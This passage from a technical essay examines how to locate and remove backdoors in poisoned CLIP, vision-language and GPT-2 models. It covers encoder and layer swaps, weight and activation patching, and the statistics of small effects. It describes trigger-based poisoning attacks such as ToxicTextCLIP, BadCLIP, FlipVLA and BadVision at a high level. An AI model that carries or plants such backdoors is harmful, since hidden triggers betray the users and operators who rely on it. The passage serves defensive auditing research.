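| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No dominant ratio |
| $a_{10}$ becomes 0.0013 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Coupled |
| $a_{10}$ becomes 0.0009 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Visual |
| $a_{01}$ becomes 0.0009 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Textual |

The cutoff in the decision rule prevents this. It is 125 times as large as ToxicTextCLIP's signal, so Xiang and colleagues recorded the checkpoint as "weak" without using the ratios.

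### How much of a score is noise

Xiang and colleagues don't state how many test cases these scores come from. If there were 10,000, the four combinations would have produced the target 13, 11, 11 and 9 times, and the change of 0.0002 would be two cases.

A different sample of test cases would give slightly different counts. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. For a proportion $p$ measured on $N$ independent cases, it is

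$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a model with 50% accuracy on a 164-question programming test.

With 10,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.00036 for the clean ToxicTextCLIP score and 0.00030 for the fully poisoned one. If the two models had used separate test cases, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{0.00036^2 + 0.00030^2}$, or about 0.00047, which is larger than the difference itself. The 95% interval for the change in target success runs from about −0.0013 to +0.0005, so we can't tell from these scores whether poisoning made the target more or less likely.

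The models probably used the same test cases, which could make the comparison more precise. In the most favourable arrangement, the poisoned model's nine successes are all among the clean model's 13, leaving four cases where only the clean model produced the target. Chance alone would give a split this uneven one time in eight.

### Dividing by almost nothing

The ratios are much noisier than the scores. An error that adds 0.0002 to the numerator of VRS changes the ratio by 0.5 when the full effect is 0.0004, but by only about 0.0002 when the full effect is 0.90. Errors in the denominator can be worse, because when the measured effect is close to zero, a few test cases can change its sign, and the ratio can jump from a large positive number to a large negative one.

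Researchers in medicine and psychology have the same problem with the "proportion mediated". They use it when a treatment affects an outcome partly through some intermediate variable, such as a drug that prevents strokes partly by lowering blood pressure. As *manymome*, a paper on a statistics package, explains, the proportion is

$$\frac{ab}{ab + c'},$$

where $ab$ is the effect through the intermediate variable and $c'$ is the rest of the effect. VRS similarly divides one encoder's effect by the total.

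*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* reviewed observational studies and found that more than a third reported the proportion mediated. It warns that this proportion is unstable with fewer than 500 participants, can fall below 0 or above 1, and can be large even when the effects are too small to matter. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 participants, *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models* found that the proportion's bias did not shrink steadily as the sample grew. The bias did shrink for measures that divided the indirect effect by the outcome's standard deviation, which doesn't approach zero when the treatment has no effect. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* got implausible proportions in simulations where the true total effect was zero.

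An ordinary confidence interval may understate the ratio's uncertainty. The usual method, the delta method, approximates the ratio with a straight line near its estimated value. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) shows that the method's 95% intervals can contain the true ratio much less than 95% of the time when the denominator is close to zero.

Fieller's interval is a better choice because it avoids the division. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents it as a series of tests, one for each possible value $c$ of the ratio. For VRS, the question is whether the scores are compatible with $a_{10} - a_{00} = c\,(a_{11} - a_{00})$. Moving everything to one side gives a sum with no denominator, and $c$ belongs in the 95% interval if

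$$\left| a_{10} - c\,a_{11} - (1-c)\,a_{00} \right| \le 1.96 \sqrt{s_{10}^2 + c^2 s_{11}^2 + (1-c)^2 s_{00}^2}.$$

Each $s$ is the standard error of the matching score. The formula assumes separate test cases for each combination. If the combinations share test cases, the tester can calculate the expression on the left for each case and use the standard error of the average of those values.

With 10,000 cases per combination, Liang-BadCLIP's VRS has an interval of about 0.999 to 1.001. For ToxicTextCLIP, every value of $c$ passes the test, so the scores rule out no value of VRS and the interval runs from minus infinity to infinity. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to these intervals, explains that the limits become infinite when the denominator is not significantly different from zero. The method is exact for normally distributed measurements, but counts as low as 9 and 13 are only roughly normal.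 *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) extends the method to other distributions and includes a version based on resampling.

### Locating a three-point loss

An encoder swap can locate a fairly small effect if the test set is large enough. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026) used one to study a loss of ability during ordinary training, without a backdoor.

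They fine-tuned a CLIP-style model on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, then tested it on 348 other classes of bird. In one test, the model had to match each photograph to a description that didn't name the bird, such as "a bird with black crown, bright yellow underparts, olive-green upperparts". Its score was highest after 20 passes through the training data (epochs) and had fallen by epoch 60, the checkpoint that did best at naming the 200 training classes. To find which encoder was responsible, Onda and colleagues combined the encoders from the two checkpoints in all four ways:

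| Image encoder | Text encoder | New birds, matched by description | New birds, matched by name | Training birds, matched by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 20 | Epoch 20 | 17.63% | 76.10% | 90.02% |
| Epoch 60 | Epoch 20 | 15.15% | 71.23% | 89.97% |
| Epoch 20 | Epoch 60 | 17.09% | 76.07% | 89.97% |
| Epoch 60 | Epoch 60 | 14.50% | 70.81% | 90.23% |

The last column shows that both hybrids still recognised the training birds about 90% of the time, so the encoders from different epochs worked together.

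Onda and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap over classes. They drew classes at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculated all four scores and the differences between them. They did this 10,000 times and took the intervals from the spread of the results. The bootstrap is paired because all four combinations are scored on the same drawn classes, so an unusually hard set of birds affects them all. Drawing classes is also more cautious than drawing individual photographs, because photographs in the same class share a description and tend to succeed or fail together.

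On descriptions, the later image encoder lowered the score by 2.53 points (95% interval 1.56 to 3.53) and the later text encoder by 0.66 points (0.15 to 1.19). The image encoder's effect was larger by 1.88 points (0.90 to 2.84), and the interaction between the two encoders was close to zero. On names, the image encoder lowered the score by 4.94 points and the text encoder by only 0.04.

The same model also shows how ratios can fail with real data. When it matched the 200 training birds to descriptions, the later text encoder raised the score by 1.45 points (0.55 to 2.37), while the later image encoder lowered it by 0.44 (from a loss of 1.84 to a gain of 0.89). The total change was a gain of 0.59 points, and its interval included zero. That total is too small to use as a denominator, even though the text encoder's effect is detectable. Dividing by the total would give the text encoder 246%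 of the effect and the image encoder −75%.

Onda and colleagues then repeated the swap on three more training runs. They fixed the rule for choosing these runs beforehand, so they couldn't select the ones that agreed with the first. These are the changes in the description score on new birds, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Test classes | Later image encoder | Later text encoder | Interaction |
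|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN5B H/14 (first run) | 348 | −2.53 (−3.53 to −1.56) | −0.66 (−1.19 to −0.15) | −0.02 (−0.52 to +0.46) |
| MetaCLIP H/14 | 348 | −0.73 (−1.54 to +0.08) | +0.06 (−0.38 to +0.50) | −0.08 (−0.52 to +0.34) |
| DFN2B L/14 | 59 | −0.56 (−2.76 to +1.59) | −0.63 (−2.38 to +0.97) | −0.74 (−2.27 to +0.84) |
| MetaCLIP L/14 | 59 | −0.69 (−4.30 to +3.14) | −0.73 (−3.77 to +2.47) | −0.52 (−2.67 to +1.54) |

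The result for MetaCLIP H/14 points in the same direction as the first run, but its interval for the image encoder just includes zero. The result was clearer when the model matched new birds by name, with a loss of 2.44 points from the image encoder (1.30 to 3.62) and almost no change from the text encoder.

The last two runs do not establish how the loss splits between the encoders. The estimated loss is 0.6 to 0.7 points for each encoder, but the estimated interactions are about as large, and every interval includes zero. The intervals also include an image-encoder loss of 2.53 points, the size found in the first run. With only 59 test classes, these runs neither confirm nor contradict that result. Onda and colleagues therefore claim the image-encoder result for the first run only.

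### What a "weak" verdict means

Under Xiang and colleagues' rule, the first of these runs would count as "weak" on descriptions. The score fell from 17.63% to 14.50%, a signal of 0.031, which is below the 0.05 cutoff even though the interval for the drop clearly excludes zero. On names, the signal was 0.053, so the same pair of checkpoints would narrowly pass.

A fixed cutoff does not adjust for the number of test cases. Suppose two models each have a true target success of 0.10. With 100 separate test cases for each, chance alone would make their scores differ by at least 0.05 in more than a quarter of comparisons. With 10,000 cases each, a difference of 0.05 is about 12 standard errors, and a real difference of 0.02 would be easy to detect but would still count as "weak".

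That omission can be serious for a backdoor. If a clean model almost never produces the target and a backdoor works on 4% of triggered images, the signal is 0.04 and the verdict is "weak". Yet an attacker who can submit 50 different triggered images has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The same signal could also come from a backdoor that works on 40% of the photographs in one class out of ten and on none of the others. Reporting target success separately for each class would reveal this.

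Even if none of 300 independent triggered cases produces the target, the true success rate could be about 1%. A backdoor with that success rate would fail in all 300 cases about 5% of the time.

It would help to split "weak" results into those where the effect is too small to matter and those where the test is inconclusive. An equivalence test separates them. The tester decides in advance how large an effect would matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that bound. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to decide whether a language model's behaviour has changed.

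With a bound of one percentage point, the change in ToxicTextCLIP would count as negligible if its scores came from 10,000 cases, because its interval would then run from −0.13 to +0.05 points. That would be good evidence against a sizeable effect in this readout. The image-encoder effect in the MetaCLIP L/14 run would remain undecided, because its interval runs from −4.30 to +3.14 points.

Neither finding means that a checkpoint is safe. Xiang and colleagues caution that a weak or negative result in one use does not show that the checkpoint is safe in others. The result applies only to the trigger, target and readout tested. For instance, ToxicTextCLIP's swap scores don't come from the attack's native retrieval task, where the attack had some success. The signal can also be weak because the reference is contaminated or because one poisoned encoder suppresses the backdoor in the other.

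### Detecting smaller effects

The simplest remedy is to use more test cases, but small effects need a lot of them. Suppose the clean model's target success is 10% and the tester wants to detect a rise to 11%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of separate cases for each model is approximately

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\big[0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.11 \times 0.89\big]}{(0.11 - 0.10)^2} \approx 14{,}700.$$

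CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images.

Comparing the models case by case is much cheaper. Suppose both models see the same triggered images, the target appears only in the poisoned model on 1.5% of them and only in the clean model on 0.5%. The difference is still one point, but the models agree on the other 98%, which add no noise to the comparison. The variance of the difference for a single image is $0.02 - 0.01^2 = 0.0199$, so the tester needs

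$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.0199}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

images, about a ninth as many. A branch swap already runs all four combinations on the same inputs, so the tester only has to save the individual answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis wherever practicable, along with a version for related questions. That version matters if the tester gets more cases by cropping the same photographs in different ways, since ten crops of one photograph are not ten independent cases.

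Continuous scores can also help. One example is the margin, the gap between the target's score and its best rival's. In their first run, Onda and colleagues measured the margin between the correct description and its strongest rival. On new birds, the average margin was −0.0645 with both encoders from epoch 20. Replacing only the image encoder with the later one lowered it to −0.0761, replacing only the text encoder lowered it to −0.0650, and replacing both lowered it to −0.0770. By this measure, the image encoder alone produced about 93% of the decline, compared with 79% when calculated from the percentages in the first table.

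However, these margins use as the rival whichever wrong description scores highest at the time, so they can fall simply because the wrong scores have spread out. When Onda and colleagues kept the rival that was strongest at epoch 20, the margin fell by 0.0036 between the two checkpoints rather than 0.0125. For a backdoor test, the tester should choose the rival before swapping anything, for example the prompt for the photograph's true class. An average margin can also miss a backdoor that works very strongly on a few images, so testers should use it alongside target success.

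Testing a model on more cases doesn't show how much the result would vary if the model were trained again. Onda and colleagues' intervals cover only the choice of test classes, because each of their models comes from a single training run. In Xiang and colleagues' repeated runs, BadTextTower's target success had a standard deviation of 0.0012, which is three times ToxicTextCLIP's signal, but they did not repeat the ToxicTextCLIP attack itself.

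Three training runs are enough to reveal large instability but give a poor estimate of the average. The usual 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average with three runs, and about 0.7 with ten. A researcher needs repeated training runs to learn where an attack usually puts its backdoor, but a company that only needs to know about one suspicious checkpoint it has downloaded does not.

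### Scores close to 1

An effect can also be hidden when target success is already at its maximum. Suppose the target's score exceeds the highest other score by 0.10 on every triggered image when only the image encoder is poisoned, and by 0.20 when both encoders are. Target success is 1 in both cases, so poisoning the text encoder seems to add nothing. If a fainter trigger lowered both margins by 0.15, target success would fall to 0 with only the image encoder poisoned but stay at 1 with both. The backdoor in the same checkpoint would then seem to depend on both poisoned encoders.

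The audit's strong results could hide differences of this kind. Liang-BadCLIP's target success was almost the same whether only its image encoder or both encoders were poisoned, but the poisoned text encoder may still have added to the target's lead. A tester could check this by recording margins, or by weakening the trigger until the fully poisoned model succeeds only about half the time and then repeating the swap.

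Measures of variation can also mislead when scores reach their maximum of 1. Bai-BadCLIP scored 1.0000 in three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0000, but the three backdoors may still have differed in strength. The standard-error formula also gives zero for a perfect score, although 10,000 successes in 10,000 cases are compatible with a true rate as low as about 0.9997.

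## Can the same test find the layer or neuron responsible?

An encoder swap can trace a backdoor to the image encoder, but that encoder has 12 layers in the CLIP models that Xiang and colleagues audited. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the image, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of 3,072 neurons that processes each position separately. A tester can restore or transplant any of these parts by copying its weights from the matching part of another model.

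### Swapping one layer at a time

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, introduced a procedure for testing layers, which they call layer substitution analysis. They developed it for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model together. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on clean data until it stops improving, then train a copy of it further on poisoned data. The first model is the clean reference and the copy is the poisoned model.
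2. Restore each layer of the poisoned model by itself and record how far target success falls. For layer $l$, the fall is $\Delta_l = a_{\text{poisoned}} - a_{\text{restored}(l)}$. Rank the layers from the largest fall to the smallest.
3. Transplant the poisoned layers into the clean model in that order, adding one more each time, until target success reaches a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the poisoned model's.

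If the poisoned model's target success is 0.95 and $\tau$ is 0.8, for example, the search stops once the hybrid reaches 0.76.

In a small five-layer convolutional network, the backdoor depended on the weights of a single fully connected layer. Restoring any other layer left the backdoor working, and transplanting the fully connected layer alone into the clean model reproduced it. Zhuang and colleagues also found small sets of critical layers in two larger image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG19. They expect later layers to matter more, because early layers detect simple features such as edges and later ones combine these into objects.

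For a model with $L$ layers, the procedure needs at most $2L$ hybrids, or 24 for a 12-layer encoder, compared with 4,096 for every combination. It needs fewer because it relies on the ranking in step 2, which can fail when two layers can each produce the backdoor alone. Suppose a model has layers A to E, and either C or D is enough. Restoring any single layer changes nothing, so all five layers tie and their order is arbitrary. A tester who transplants A, B and C in that order will stop at C and report all three, although A and B do nothing. Zhuang and colleagues argue that restoring any layer in the final set would weaken the backdoor, but in this example restoring any one of the three has no effect.

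The tester could rule out A and B by taking each layer back out of the final hybrid in turn, but would need to return to the original poisoned model to find D.

A follow-up, *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026), uses the same kind of ranking and search but reports that transplanted layers often work badly in their new model, where both clean accuracy and target success can fall. Foroughi and colleagues explain that each layer depends on the outputs of earlier layers, and a poisoned layer has learned to use features that a clean model may not produce. A failed transplant is therefore weak evidence that a layer doesn't carry the backdoor, especially if clean accuracy has fallen too.

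How the two models are trained may affect how well their layers fit together. Zhuang and colleagues train the poisoned model from the finished clean one, so the two differ only by the poisoned training. Foroughi and colleagues train both from the same earlier model, so each has changed in its own way. A tester shouldn't repair a badly fitting hybrid by training it on triggered examples, because this could create the backdoor the test is meant to locate.

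### Transplanting a single head or neuron

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the transplant test to individual attention heads and neurons. They studied instruction following in language models, not backdoors. They compared a base model with a version that its developers had trained further to follow instructions, such as writing a whole answer in capital letters. Their main pair was the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and they repeated some tests on models with 8 and 13 billion parameters.

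Call the two models $M_{\text{base}}$ and $M_{\text{sft}}$ ("sft" stands for supervised fine-tuning). For a component $c$ with weights $\Theta^{(c)}$, the replacement operator builds a hybrid, $M_c$, in which the value of each weight $p$ is

$$\theta_p = \begin{cases} \theta_p^{\text{sft}} & \text{if } p \in \Theta^{(c)}, \\ \theta_p^{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The hybrid has the tuned model's weights in $c$ and the base model's weights everywhere else. The input stays the same. For a neuron, $\Theta^{(c)}$ contains the weights that determine when it activates and the weights through which it affects the rest of the model. For an attention head, it contains only the query and output weights. Sun and colleagues leave out the key and value weights because some models share them between heads. A head can therefore score low because the change that matters is in its key or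 value weights.

Instruction following has no single target output to count, so they used an internal readout. They gave the tuned model pairs of inputs that differed only in whether the instruction was present, and averaged the differences between its activations to get a direction $v$ that represents the instruction. Adding $v$ to the base model's activations made it follow the instruction more often, and they took their measurements at the layer where this worked best. The readout $F(M,x)$ is the similarity between model $M$'s activation at that layer and $v$.

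The restoration score is the share of the gap between the two models that one transplanted component closes, averaged over inputs:

$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_c, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{sft}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}\right].$$

Despite the word "restoration", $E_w(c)$ measures a transplant. It has the same form as VRS, with a head or neuron in place of the image encoder, but it calculates a ratio for each input before averaging, so a single input with a tiny gap can distort it. Suppose a component closes 0.10 of a 0.40 gap on one input and lowers the readout by 0.01 on another, where the gap is only 0.01. The two ratios are 0.25 and −1, and their average is −0.375, even though the component closed a net 0.09 of the total gap of 0.41, or 22%.

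Testing every neuron this way is slow, so Sun and colleagues also use a first-order approximation. It estimates the effect of a transplant from the slope of the readout, without building the hybrid. If $\Delta\theta_p$ is the difference between the tuned and the base model in weight $p$, then

$$F(M_c, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x) \approx \sum_{p \in \Theta^{(c)}} \Delta\theta_p \, \frac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

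Dividing by the same gap as before gives an estimate of $E_w(c)$. One backward pass through the base model gives the slopes for all its weights, so the tester can score every component at once.

The approximation fails when weights matter only in combination. Suppose a neuron's effect is the product of an input weight and an output weight, both 0 in the base model and 1 in the tuned model. Transplanting both raises the effect from 0 to 1. But changing either weight alone leaves the effect at 0, so both slopes are 0 and the approximation predicts no change.

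Sun and colleagues measured how often the two methods agreed about the top 20 heads and the top 1,000 neurons, averaged over six tasks:

| Model | Parts | Exact transplants | Approximation | Agreement on top parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Heads | 6.4 minutes | 4.0 seconds | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Neurons | 25 hours | 5.9 seconds | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Heads | 18 minutes | 4.6 seconds | 68% |
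| Llama-3.1-8B | Neurons | 5.6 days | 5.2 seconds | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | Heads | 52 minutes | 15.5 seconds | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B | Neurons | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

In the largest model, the approximation misses about half of the 1,000 most important neurons. It is good enough to shortlist neurons for exact testing, as Sun and colleagues recommend, but a neuron's absence from the shortlist is only weak evidence that it is unimportant.

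The exact test mostly picked out neurons in early layers. To check that the internal readout reflected real behaviour, Sun and colleagues transplanted the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model, which recovered a substantial part of the tuned model's ability to follow instructions. The neurons were partly task-specific, since transplanting the top 2,000 for one kind of instruction usually helped most with that kind.

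These results cover six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Sun and colleagues left out the other tasks because the direction $v$ was too weak to measure reliably. A backdoor test could avoid this problem by replacing the base model with the clean reference and the tuned model with the poisoned checkpoint, then measuring the target's margin on triggered inputs.

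### Where a signal starts and where it passes through

Activation patching copies activations instead of weights. A component can pass this test by relaying a signal that another component produced, so passing it does not show the same thing as passing a weight-transplant test.

In a simple model, one neuron multiplies the trigger $x$ by a weight $w$, and a later head multiplies the result by $r$, so the output is $rwx$. Suppose $x = 1$ and $r = 1$ in both the clean and the poisoned model, but $w = 0$ in the clean model and $w = 1$ in the poisoned one. Copying the head's activation from the poisoned model into the clean one changes the output from 0 to 1, which makes the head look responsible. Copying the head's weight instead has no effect, because $r$ is the same in both models, but copying the neuron's weight does change the output to 1.

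Sun and colleagues saw this kind of difference when they ran both tests on the same models and inputs. Activation patching mostly selected attention heads in the middle layers, while weight transplants mostly selected neurons in earlier layers, and the two lists had little in common. Disabling a few of the heads chosen by activation patching badly damaged performance, but transplanting them into the base model recovered little of it. This is what one would expect if the heads relay a signal that the model needs but that they can't produce themselves. Transplanting the early neurons recovered much more.

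Sun and colleagues then traced which neurons fed into the top 20 heads. On average, weight transplants had also identified about 35% of these neurons. The overlap supports the idea that the neurons produce a signal and the heads relay it, but some overlap is expected because both methods use the same differences in weights.

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same distinction in a backdoored version of OpenVLA-OFT, a model that predicts a robot's movements from camera images and written instructions. All the altered weights were in the projector, a small network that passes visual features to the language model, whose own weights were unchanged.

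Zhao and colleagues ran the poisoned model on 500 inputs that contained the trigger and restored selected activations inside the language model to the values that the original model gave for the same input. They then measured the action error, which is the average absolute difference between the movements predicted by the two models:

| Activations restored | Action error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21760 |
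| Visual keys in the first block | 0.00255 |
| Visual values in the first block | 0.10175 |
| Text positions after the first block | 0.00458 |
| Everything except text positions after the first block | 0.21737 |

In an attention layer, the key at each position affects how strongly other positions attend to it, and the value is the information they receive from it. Restoring the visual keys removed 98.8% of the error, while restoring the values removed about half. The remaining error of roughly 0.10 was still twice the level that Zhao and colleagues treat as potentially damaging.

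The keys and values also interact. Restoring only the values leaves an error of 0.10175 from the altered keys, and restoring only the keys leaves an error of 0.00255 from the altered values. When both are altered, the error is more than twice the sum of these two. One likely reason is that the altered keys change how much attention the visual positions receive, which gives the altered values at those positions more influence.

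By the end of the first block, the disturbance had moved to the text positions. Leaving only those positions altered preserved 99.9% of the error, while leaving only the visual positions altered preserved 1.3%. The tester would still have to replace the projector, because the language model's weights were already clean and replacing them would change nothing. Someone who saw only these results might wrongly suspect the first block or the part of the model that handles text.

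Information also moves from visual to text positions without a backdoor, though it usually takes more layers. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, gave seven models blurred, noisy or dark photographs that made them answer questions wrongly. They then restored the activations at the image positions to their values for the clear photograph, which repaired many answers if done early enough in the language model. Past a certain layer, which differed between models, restoring them no longer helped much because the text positions had already taken in the damaged information.

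For a few layers in between, restoring either the image positions or the text positions can be enough to recover the answer. A tester who damages only one set of positions there may see no effect and wrongly conclude that those positions carry no useful information. As with two encoders, some of these tests duplicate each other. Putting damaged image activations into the clean run gives the same hybrid as putting clean text activations into the damaged run, so Bhutani and colleagues don't count the two as separate evidence.

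They also found that a simple classifier could still read the answer from the model's activations at layers where restoring the image positions no longer repaired it. So detecting a backdoor's signal in a layer doesn't show that replacing that layer's activations would stop the backdoor.

### Locating backdoors in language models

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, used mean ablation to look for backdoors in GPT-2 models that produced toxic text after a trigger phrase. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average output on inputs without the trigger. Unlike restoration, it needs no clean reference, but it also removes whatever else the component was doing.

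In toy models with three layers, ablating any of the three MLPs eliminated the toxic output. Each MLP was necessary, so the test couldn't narrow the backdoor down to one of them. In the larger model, with 24 layers, the backdoor was mostly sensitive to MLPs in the early layers. A toxicity classifier gave the model's triggered output an average score of 0.29. Ablating a single MLP had these effects:

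| MLP ablated | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00 |
| Layer 2 | 0.16 |
| Layer 3 | 0.13 |
| Layer 4 | 0.19 |
| Layer 5 | 0.30 |
| Layer 6 | 0.13 |
| Layers 2 and 3 together | 0.12 |

The score of 0.00 for layer 1 is misleading, because without that MLP the model could no longer write coherent text.

The effects of layers 2 and 3 overlap. Ablating them separately lowers the score by 0.13 and 0.16, respectively. If these effects added up, ablating both would bring the score to zero, but it falls only to 0.12, hardly lower than after ablating layer 3 alone. The rest of the backdoor must work through other parts of the model.

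Lamparth and Reuel also tried activation patching in the toy models, replacing activations from triggered inputs with activations from harmless ones. The results pointed to the first and third MLPs, but Lamparth and Reuel considered this evidence inconclusive because the replacements disrupted the model too much.

Another test is to freeze part of a model while it trains on poisoned data. If the resulting backdoor is weaker, the model needed to change that part to learn it well. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 lowered the toxicity score from 0.29 to 0.14. But freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 lowered it at least as much, to between 0.12 and 0.14, even though ablating layers that late in the finished model had no significant effect. Training can find a different solution when a part is frozen, so this test doesn't show which part carries the backdoor in a model trained with nothing frozen.

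Freezing and transplanting can agree, however, and because the two tests have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) divided the layers of vision-language models into early, middle and late thirds and studied which ones improve during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards correct answers. Transplanting layers from after this stage into the checkpoint from before it improved the checkpoint's reasoning, and the useful changes were mainly in the middle and late thirds. Freezing either of those thirds during training removed most of the gain, while freezing the early third had a much weaker effect.

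### Different models, different places

The early layers mattered most in Lamparth and Reuel's language models, whereas Zhuang and colleagues expected later layers to matter most in image classifiers. The two studies used different architectures, triggers and tests, so we can't tell which difference explains the contrast. A study of ordinary image damage gives a better comparison because it used the same test on three models.

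Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, damaged photographs in 15 ways, such as blur, noise and fog. For each attention block and MLP in a model's image encoder, they replaced the output for the damaged photograph with the output for the clean one. They then measured how much this recovered of the correct answer's lost lead over the wrong ones. In these three models, the best places for a repair were different:

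- In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the first MLP recovered most of the damage from smooth changes such as blur. Attention blocks in the middle and at the end helped with many kinds of damage.
- In Ovis2-4B, repairs worked across a broad range of places, including attention blocks in the middle and MLPs near the end.
- In InternVL3-2B, many blocks in the middle each recovered a little, and none stood out.

In InternVL3-2B, restoring some early parts individually worsened answers to blurred and similarly damaged photographs, perhaps because the clean output of one part didn't fit the damaged outputs around it. With one exception, no single part in any model recovered more than about half the loss.

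The exception was the last MLP in Ovis2-4B's image encoder, which seemed to recover almost all of it. But this MLP produces most of its layer's output, so replacing it is close to replacing everything the encoder has computed up to that point. Piórczyński and colleagues therefore don't attribute the recovery to the MLP itself. Any backdoor test near the end of a network needs the same caution, because a clean activation there may already contain the whole answer.

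Piórczyński and colleagues also tried restoring smaller and smaller pieces of the encoder's final output. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they had to restore about a third of the image positions, or 60% of the numbers at every position, to recover half of the accuracy lost to noise. They concluded that no small subset carries the damage. But Bhutani and colleagues needed to restore only 12 to 23 image positions to recover half of what restoring all positions recovered, in four models with an image encoder.

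Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the two studies chose positions. Piórczyński and colleagues chose them at random or by the size or variability of their clean activations. Bhutani and colleagues ranked them by how much changing each one from damaged to clean pushed the model toward the answer it gave for the clear photograph. Bhutani and colleagues needed four to fifteen times as many positions when they chose at random. The two studies also used different models and questions, and Bhutani and colleagues tested only photographs that the model got right when clear and wrong when damaged. Still, the comparison suggests that a backdoor may have a small carrier even if a random search didn't find one.

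### What smaller parts cost

Testing smaller parts can give a more precise answer, but the number of tests grows quickly. For the image encoder in Xiang and colleagues' audit, restoring every part once would take this long at ten seconds per test:

| Part | Number in the encoder | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | 2 minutes |
| Attention head | 144 | 24 minutes |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | 4.3 days |

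Testing neurons in pairs would take about 215 years. A sensible approach is to test layers first, then use the first-order approximation to choose neurons for exact tests within the layers that matter. This approach can still miss a layer whose effect another layer can replace.

Testing small parts also requires a more closely related clean reference. The order of neurons within an MLP is arbitrary, because exchanging two neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the model's behavior. Neuron 500 may have completely different functions in two models trained separately from scratch, in which case the tester learns nothing from transplanting it. The problem is much smaller when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because fine-tuning usually leaves most neurons in their original roles.

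Redundancy also becomes harder to see. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.002 to the target's score, and together they put it 0.10 ahead of its best rival. Restoring one neuron reduces the lead to 0.098, so target success doesn't change. The tester would have to restore 51 of them before the target fell behind. Sun and colleagues found similar behaviour in their early neurons. Disabling a fairly small group made instruction following collapse suddenly, although no single neuron accounted for the collapse. Measuring the target's margin instead of target success would reveal these small contributions. Some effects, such as the hardware-triggered differences that build up over many layers, may not be carried by any small part of the model.

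Finally, testing thousands of parts produces false alarms. If none of the encoder's 36,864 neurons had any effect, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about 1,800 of them. The tester can avoid most of these by choosing candidate neurons on one set of triggered images and confirming them on another. During confirmation, the tester should also compare the candidates with random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layers, because replacing enough neurons of any kind can disturb a model.

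## Does finding the responsible part tell you how to remove the backdoor?

It does if the repair is the same operation as the test. When a tester restores the image encoder of a poisoned CLIP model and target success falls to the baseline, the hybrid they measured is the repaired model. Restoring Liang-BadCLIP's image encoder removed its backdoor without anyone needing to know which weights inside the encoder were responsible. The swap didn't test fine-tuning or weight editing, so for those repairs the location only suggests where to start.

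### What a clean encoder throws away

Replacing an encoder also discards anything useful it learned along with the backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on ordinary image datasets with 3% of the training data poisoned. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this training raised clean accuracy from 62.5% to 88.8%. Because the text encoder was kept frozen, restoring the original image encoder would bring back the original model exactly. This would remove the backdoor but also lose the 26 points of accuracy gained on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the loss would be about 8 points.

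An owner with trusted training data can fine-tune the clean encoder again. Someone who downloaded the fine-tuned model from a stranger probably can't, so a more selective repair is worth trying. If the poisoned checkpoint does nothing useful that the public model doesn't, going back to the public model is simplest.

The replacement encoder also has to be compatible with the one that stays.

### Larger models built on a poisoned encoder

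Many vision-language models pass the output of a downloaded, frozen image encoder through a connector to a language model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tested how a poisoned encoder affects such a model. The attack, BadVision, changes only the image encoder, so that any picture containing a faint noise pattern gets an embedding close to that of a target image.

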